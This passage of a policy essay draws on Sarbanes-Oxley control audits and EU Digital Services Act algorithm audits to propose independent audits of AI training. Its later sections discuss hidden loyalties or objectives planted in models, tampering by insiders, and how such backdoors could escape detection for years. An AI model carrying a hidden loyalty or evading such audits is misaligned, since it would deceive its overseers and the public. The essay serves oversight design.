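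Peter Iliev came closer to a fair test by comparing otherwise similar companies just above and just below the size threshold. He found that companies subject to section 404 had lower accruals, which are amounts a company records before cash changes hands and which managers can use to make profits look better. In *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley*, even Cunningham (2025), a critic of the rule, cites the study as evidence of a benefit. Iliev also found that the rule raised small companies' audit costs and lowered their stock returns.

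In 2020 the SEC exempted a group of companies with less than $100 million in yearly revenue from auditor attestation, and many of them stopped getting it. A 2024 working paper by Jennifer McCallen and colleagues, which the SEC cites, found no significant difference afterward between these companies and those still covered, either in the weaknesses that managers reported or in the quality of the accounts. However, auditors had recently tested the newly exempt companies' controls, which may take years to weaken.

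The evidence that auditors find weaknesses is stronger than the evidence that they prevent errors. SEC staff concluded in a 2011 study that auditors' testing had generally led companies to disclose deficiencies that management had not previously disclosed.

The SEC's proposal would exempt 1,596 more companies from auditor attestation, about 60 percent of those that now need it. Georgiev, a law professor who opposes the proposal, points out that they include GE Vernova, an energy equipment maker with $144 billion of publicly held shares (Georgiev, 2026). If the SEC adopts the rule, researchers could get better evidence of what happens to controls at very large companies when auditors stop testing them.

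### What an attestation costs

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) has the latest government figures on audit fees. GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from section 404(b) between 2020 and 2022. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared for the change, and rose by another $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all companies and that auditors do not bill separately for attestation.

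Companies also spend money on their own staff and software, though much of this goes toward management's assessment, which every public company must perform. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, the internal costs of complying with the Act averaged about $700,000 a year for companies with one location and about $1.6 million for those with ten or more.

Some companies report much higher costs. One audit committee member told GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls rose from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that the audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The chief executive of Arcutis, which develops skin treatments, told Congress the company had spent $11 million on section 404(b), according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*.

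Exemptions also have costs. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated that the exempt companies in their sample saved $388 million in audit fees, according to Mondaq's *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation*. But they also estimated that these companies lost $719 million through worse operating performance because they left weak controls unfixed. The loss estimate is less certain because the researchers had to infer which companies had unreported weaknesses.

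Cost is a weak objection for a leading AI developer. Even ten times the median increase GAO found would be about $2.2 million a year, a tiny share of what such a company spends on chips. The cost would be a heavier burden for a small developer, as it is for small public companies.

### Weaknesses that came to light too late

An attestation should warn investors about weak controls before the accounts go wrong. Rice and Weber (2012) tested whether it does in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* by reading the control reports that companies had filed with accounts they later restated. They chose companies whose errors they could link to weak controls.

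Rice and Weber found that only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a material weakness at the time. The others had said that their controls were effective, and the share reporting a weakness fell during the study period. Later research has found much the same. In a 2023 study cited by GAO, auditors had given adverse opinions on controls to 34 percent of companies before they restated. The other 66 percent had favorable opinions, which the auditors revised after the problem became public.

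These figures probably make auditors look worse than they are, because the researchers studied only companies that restated. Suppose 100 companies had serious weaknesses and auditors reported 60 of them. Fifty of those 60 fixed the problem in time, and the other ten restated. Of the 40 companies that auditors missed, 20 restated. A researcher who looked only at the 30 restatements would find that auditors had reported weaknesses at just a third of the companies, although they had reported them at 60 percent of all the companies that had them. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to weak controls that never lead to a restatement.

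Their results on which companies fail to report weaknesses are more troubling for AI. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, used one of the largest audit firms or paid their auditor more for other services. Most leading AI developers are large and need a lot of outside capital. Companies were more likely to report a weakness if the auditor put in more effort, or if the auditor or the managers had recently changed. The result for new auditors gives some support to replacing a developer's auditor every few years.

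Companies also faced little risk of penalties for failing to disclose weak controls. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied 659 companies that restated their financial results between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Global Compliance News reports that 134 of them, about 20 percent, had disclosed material weaknesses beforehand. According to the American Accounting Association, the researchers found no evidence that regulators enforced section 404 against the rest, even where the misstatement was probably deliberate. Companies that had disclosed their weaknesses were more likely to face penalties than those that had not.

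A law on AI training should not repeat this mistake. If the hypothetical developer reported in March that one administrator could alter both code and logs, it should face a smaller penalty than if it had hidden the problem until a regulator found it in August.

### What inspectors found in the auditors' files

In December 2012 the PCAOB published a report on its inspections of control audits in 2010. In 46 of 309 audits, or 15 percent, the audit firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion on the company's controls, according to Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB finds common threads in ICFR audit deficiencies* (2012). In 85 percent of those 46 cases, the firm also lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the company's accounts, according to Investment Executive.

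Several of the common failings would matter just as much in an audit of AI training. Some auditors did not test the controls that addressed the main risks. Others relied on reports from the company's computer systems without testing the data in them enough, or tested controls partway through the year and did too little to cover the remaining months. The PCAOB listed staff cuts, poor training and poor communication with the audit firms' own information systems specialists among the possible causes.

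Inspection results did not improve quickly. The preliminary deficiency rate for the 2011 inspections was 22 percent, according to Financial Planning's *Accounting Board Report Highlights Audit Deficiencies*. The Accountant reports that deficiencies remained similarly common in the following years.

The PCAOB's more recent headline rate is the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. It was 46 percent across all inspected firms in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest firms it fell from 26 to 20 percent, and PCAOB staff reported further improvement in 2025. These rates are not comparable with the earlier 15 percent, which covered only opinions on controls.

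An audit is deficient when the auditor gathered too little evidence to support the opinion, so the accounts may still be right and the controls sound. The rates also overstate how common poor audits are, because inspectors choose many of the audits they examine for being risky. But readers learn very little from an unsupported opinion, and the same would be true of an opinion on AI training from an auditor who had never tested whether the run register was complete.

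### Cunningham's objection

Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2025 that complying with control requirements is not the same as reporting accurately. He argues that Sarbanes-Oxley has blurred this distinction by treating the audit of controls as equal to the audit of the accounts. As a result, he says, companies design controls that are easy to audit instead of controls that work, and auditors spend hours documenting tests instead of examining the difficult accounting judgments that often lead to restatements. He notes that American public companies disclosed 479 restatements in 2024, over 25 percent more than in 2020. He also cites figures from the Center for Audit Quality, an industry group, showing that only 8 to 26 percent of the control reports that preceded a material restatement in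 2013–2022 mentioned an issue behind it.

Cunningham is right that controls do not guarantee accuracy, but auditors claim to give only reasonable assurance. Restatement counts are also ambiguous, because they can rise when auditors get better at finding old errors. Restatements peaked at 1,788 in 2006, soon after auditors began testing controls under the Act, and remain far below that peak even after the recent rise.

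Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis found that companies whose auditors reported material weaknesses in internal controls were more likely to have a fraud come to light within three years. They did not weigh this benefit against the costs of section 404(b), but CPA Practice Advisor (2017) quotes Ege as saying that the finding should make lawmakers "think extra hard before repealing or curtailing this rule".

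For AI training, the best reply to Cunningham is that nobody can yet check a finished model for a hidden loyalty as reliably as an auditor can check a bank balance. His alternative, having auditors concentrate on whether the accounts are accurate, therefore isn't available.

His warning about easily audited controls still applies. The hypothetical developer could satisfy an auditor with 4,000 recorded approvals from reviewers who had barely read the changes. An audit firm could also spend its whole budget matching names and dates without ever asking a specialist what a change to the scoring program would do.

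### From accounts to algorithms

The European Union already requires independent audits of algorithms as well as accounts. Its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 37, these services must pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company met its obligations under the Act, such as acting on reports of illegal content, explaining how its recommendation system ranks posts, and assessing and reducing risks to elections or children.

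As in finance, the company chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor cannot sell the company related consulting services in the 12 months before or after the audit, and cannot charge a fee that depends on the result. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. It must also publish the report, though it may remove confidential information from the public version. The European Commission and the national regulator receive the full text.

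Accounting firms did most of the first audits, which the platforms published in late 2024. EY audited Google's services and Meta's Facebook and Instagram, Deloitte audited Microsoft's Bing and LinkedIn, and KPMG audited TikTok. X hired FTI Consulting, and the foundation behind Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, which specializes in assessing algorithms.

The auditor gives each obligation a separate conclusion of positive, positive with comments or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, much as a single material weakness leads to an adverse opinion under Sarbanes-Oxley. Many of the first overall opinions were negative, even though the auditors found that the companies had met most of their obligations. The separate conclusions are more useful than the overall opinion, which does not distinguish a company with one minor failure from one with twenty serious failures.

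The auditors' biggest difficulty was the lack of clear criteria. For example, the Act requires measures against risks to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether a recommendation system met that standard. The Commission published detailed rules for the audits in February 2024, about halfway through the first audit year, but they did not settle such questions. The rules leave companies to supply their own benchmarks, which auditors can comment on. An auditor who accepts a company's benchmark may confirm only that the company did what it had decided to do.

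The Act requires companies to cooperate with auditors, so access was less of a problem in principle. But some auditors, including Facebook's, gave no conclusion on certain obligations because the Commission was already investigating compliance with them. Their caution is understandable, but it left readers without an independent opinion on some of the most disputed questions.

The later audits had a broader scope and somewhat better criteria. They covered services the Commission had added to its list, such as the shopping sites Shein and Temu. From July 2025, platforms that had signed the EU's code of conduct on disinformation also had to have their commitments under the code audited. That month, the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, which gave auditors more specific measures to look for. The White House Accord could develop in a similar way if its signatories or a regulator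 replaced its general promises with detailed public standards.

The European rules require a company that gets less than a fully positive audit opinion to respond within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations. For each recommendation, the company must state what it will do or why it will not follow it. Sarbanes-Oxley has no such requirement, but a training audit should include one.

But these audits were not designed to find insiders who secretly alter an algorithm. In February 2023, before the strictest rules took effect, Platformer reported that engineers at Twitter (now X) had changed its ranking system to multiply the reach of Elon Musk's posts by 1,000. Musk owned the company, so an auditor who looked only for unapproved changes might have found nothing wrong. Today, an auditor might catch such a change under the rules on explaining how recommendations work, if someone told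 her about it or she tested the ranking system herself.

The Commission acted more directly in January 2025, when it ordered X to keep internal documents about changes to its recommendation algorithms for the rest of the year. A similar order would require an AI developer to keep the records an auditor needs to check for tampering.

### Which results apply to deliberate tampering?

Most of the evidence from finance concerns mistakes rather than fraud. GAO cites a study of 18,797 restatements over 25 years, of which 312, or less than 2 percent, were associated with fraud. Comparing exempt companies with others therefore mainly shows whether attestation reduces carelessness, not how well it stops someone who is trying to get around the controls.

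The study by Donelson, Ege and McInnis is more relevant because it covers only fraud. Auditors had reported material weaknesses beforehand in 36 of its 127 cases (28 percent). This suggests that control audits can give some warning of deliberate wrongdoing but usually do not. The finding that large companies in need of capital are less likely to report their weaknesses is also relevant because it concerns the incentives of managers and auditors.

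All of these figures also depend on someone discovering the truth. Financial auditors get feedback because false accounts tend to be exposed. A company that invents profits still has to pay its staff and lenders in real money, and may go bankrupt when the money runs out, as Wirecard did. Investors then sue, and courts and regulators obtain the auditor's files. The PCAOB can use what it learns to change its standards, and audit firms can change their training. Researchers can count how many failed companies had received clean opinions.

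Outside evidence also provides some check on audits of online platforms. Users notice when a platform ignores their complaints, outside researchers can study what it recommends, and the European Commission runs its own investigations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included a misleading verification badge and an inadequate public database of advertisements. Anyone can compare those findings with what X's auditor had concluded about the same obligations.

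A hidden loyalty in an AI model might produce no feedback, such as complaints or financial losses, until somebody used it or a rare situation triggered it.

Years without a scandal would therefore be weaker evidence in AI than in finance. Suppose that 1 percent of companies with clean opinions have serious fraud in their accounts, and that such fraud comes to light within five years 80 percent of the time. If five years pass without a scandal at one of these companies, the chance that it had such fraud falls from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent:

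(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99) ≈ 0.002

Now suppose that 1 percent of AI models with clean opinions have a hidden loyalty, but that a hidden loyalty has only a 10 percent chance of being discovered within five years. If five years pass without a discovery, the same calculation, with 0.9 in place of 0.2, gives about a 0.9 percent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, barely below the original 1 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI.

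The lack of feedback would also make it hard for auditors to improve. If one firm tested every change to the scoring program and another tested only 25, both might have spotless records ten years later. Developers would have no evidence that the more thorough audit was worth the extra money, and the cheaper firm would probably win more clients.

Auditors could create some feedback themselves by planting harmless violations and having a second firm repeat some of the tests. Developers could also keep every released model, with its training data and logs, for at least ten years. Whenever researchers found a better way to detect hidden objectives, an independent team could apply it to every old model that had received a clean opinion and publish the results. If the team found a hidden loyalty, investigators could use the auditor's files to work out which test should have caught it.
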